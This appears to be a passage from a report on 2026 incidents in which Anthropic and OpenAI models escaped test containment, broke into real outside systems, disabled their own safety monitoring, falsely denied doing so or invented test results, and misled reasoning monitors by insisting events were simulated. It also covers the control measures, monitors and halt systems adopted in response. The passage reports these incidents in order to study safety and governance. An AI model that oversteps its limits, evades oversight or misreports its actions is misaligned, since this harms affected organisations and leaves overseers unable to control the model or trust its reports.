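| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

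In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped its attack without prompting. But according to the company's September assessment, the model continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw a single result, without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Working on the task therefore seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence. A model well into a task may be a poor judge of whether it has left the permitted area, so its judgment can't replace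 a working boundary.

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones. They resumed under new rules, which Anthropic published on August 31:

1. Testers check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
2. Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target may look for another one.
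3. The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
4. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside that scope.

Anthropic also now recommends that prompts say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording describes the environment, and when that description was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake. The new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open.

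Anthropic's new monitor for its own tests blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. It tested them when it already knew what had happened, so this isn't strong evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar failure.

### A request taken as consent

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

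Whatever the cause, the agents could act on their misreading. If monitoring settings are locked, an agent that misreads an instruction can't weaken its own oversight by changing them. The false denial is a reason to keep records that don't depend on the agent's account. Among those of the 290 reports that describe the agent's reaction to the harm, 11% of agents also made false claims about what had happened, such as inventing test results.

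Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar assumption about consent when it attacked a real company. The company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network, and the model took this to mean that the company was in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits the experiments on ambiguous requests, in which agents stayed within limits once the user had stated them.

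OpenAI had already delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 over unauthorised behaviour, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI said it needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that helps a model get past a minor test failure becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate limit.

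OpenAI's monitoring of staff use can reveal an agent interfering with its oversight, provided the agent can't turn off this monitoring too.

### A reviewer who dismissed the warning

Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks, and some of these tasks are faulty. In a faulty task, a model may be able to get a high score by cheating, or may have no honest way to succeed. Automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides whether to remove or fix them.

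By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use and returned them to use only after repairing them. But Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

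Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such faulty tasks to see how much they could matter. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that many faulty tasks together can make a model more dangerous. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to the break-ins, but there is no evidence from this experiment that the tasks reviewers wrongly dismissed caused any particular incident.

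Automated reviewers can also dismiss a real danger. After the break-ins, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning once a run is over. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Hiding an agent's explanations from the reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem, since Claude Code's reviewer, which doesn't see them, would have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

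### Failures that surfaced months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

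Whichever of OpenAI's limits failed, the agent's access affected an organisation that hadn't agreed to it. A company can decide how much risk to accept on its own computers, but the owner of an outside system can't respond to a breach that nobody has reported.

The Claude incidents also went unnoticed for months. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. It found the other three in July, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything.

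The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January case because the AI-assisted search for runs with internet access overlooked some. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of model activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. A model's search can miss cases, so this result makes other serious incidents less likely but doesn't rule them out.

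OpenAI has since set rules for disclosing incidents. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's internal safety advisory group settles disagreements. The company also says it searches for incidents without waiting for staff to report them. These rules don't guarantee that an affected organisation will hear about a breach quickly.

### OpenAI's pauses and new containment

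The incident that prompted Anthropic's search took place in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, which nobody had told them to target, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which Claude models used a connection that was already open, while OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Checking that a boundary matches its design wouldn't have revealed that flaw.

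In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It also introduced a rule for the most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

In another failure, on September 20, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. That is much longer than the August rule appears to allow. Most of the delay came after a person began to examine the alert.

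OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the arrangements now in place. 日本時事新聞 describes the main ones:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access. A sandbox restricts the model's access, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.
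- OpenAI's strongest models, working in teams, continually try to break through these barriers.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and stops the work automatically.

Staff can also halt a model through Control Room, but the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. On September 20, staff took more than two hours to decide, so a faster halt alone would have made little difference. The automatic stop addresses that delay, but only for the kinds of failure it can detect.

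The halt acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. OpenAI also designed it to cut off output if the halt system fails. The delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the containment tests found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed frontier training. Repeated failed attempts to breach a boundary can't prove that it has no gaps left, especially against a later, more capable model.

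In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered. It also said that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay.

### Do these measures go far enough?

Part of the disagreement is about monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) pointed out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The Mythos 5 incident supports the critics, since the model's reasoning would have misled a monitor. But OpenAI's system also examines the model's actions and internal activity, so it doesn't depend only on honest reasoning.

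Another objection is that the strongest containment applies only during research, when OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Once staff begin to use the model for real work outside that containment, OpenAI depends more on alignment and monitoring. A staged release review is supposed to establish that the model is ready, so the review's tests have to predict how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

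Recent incidents give reason to doubt such predictions. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the break-ins. It has since tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but 30% is still high for a model with access to real systems. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the rate may be different in the real world.

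On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

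OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The incidents support Anthropic's point about internal use, because the models that broke into Hugging Face and into the organisations in the Claude tests were being tested, not serving customers. Axios's account doesn't show how many employees share these concerns, and outsiders can't check the internal tests behind them.

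Outside experts have focused on who decides whether a model is safe enough. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, several academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also wanted evidence that improvements hold beyond the tests in which a problem first appeared. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, warned that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how a group will behave.

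In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement partly meets the demand for independent evidence, but it is voluntary.

The companies also argue that they can't solve the problem alone. Anthropic supports a verifiable agreement to slow frontier development across the industry. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff in September about a joint voluntary pause, though agreement with competitors could be difficult. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments, not AI companies, to set enforceable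 limits on how frontier models are developed, and told the Science Media Centre that slowing down wasn't the point.
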